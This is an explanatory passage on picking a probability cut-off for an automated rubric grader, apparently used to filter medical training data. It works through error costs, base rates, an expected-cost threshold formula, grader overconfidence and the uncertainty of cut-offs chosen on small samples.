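Someone filtering medical training data might use the first cost column, because a bad answer does harm and a discarded good one is easy to replace. The best cut-off is then 0.97, even though the grader rejects 27 of the 60 criteria that were met at that cut-off. If good answers were scarce and expensive, the last column would apply, and the lenient cut-off of 0.5 would be best.

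The best cut-off depends on the share of criteria that are met as well as on the penalties for errors. If 90% of the criteria were met and a wrong acceptance still carried a penalty of 4, the best of these cut-offs would be 0.7, with a total penalty of 27. The cut-off of 0.97 would give a total of 45, which is worse than accepting everything.

The table also shows how much better discrimination would help. With 60% of criteria met and wrong acceptances weighted four times as heavily as wrong rejections, the grader with a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 76% would have a weighted error total of 41, slightly less than the original grader's at its best cut-off. It would wrongly reject 3 met criteria instead of 27.

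If the grader's probabilities were accurate, nobody would need to search for the cut-off. Accepting a criterion with probability $s$ of being met has an expected cost of $(1-s)c_A$, and rejecting it costs $s\,c_R$, so acceptance is cheaper when

$$s > \frac{c_A}{c_A+c_R}$$

With costs of 4 and 1, the formula gives 0.8. In the example, 0.97 does better than 0.9, which suggests that the grader is overconfident and that labels are a better guide than the formula.

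A cut-off chosen on a small sample can easily be the wrong one. With 100 met and 100 unmet criteria, the apparent saving of 10 from moving the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.97 has a 95% interval from about −2 to 22. The developer should check the chosen cut-off on fresh labels, and again when the system under test changes. Penalty criteria need their own cut-off, because raising the cut-off for them lets more faults through.
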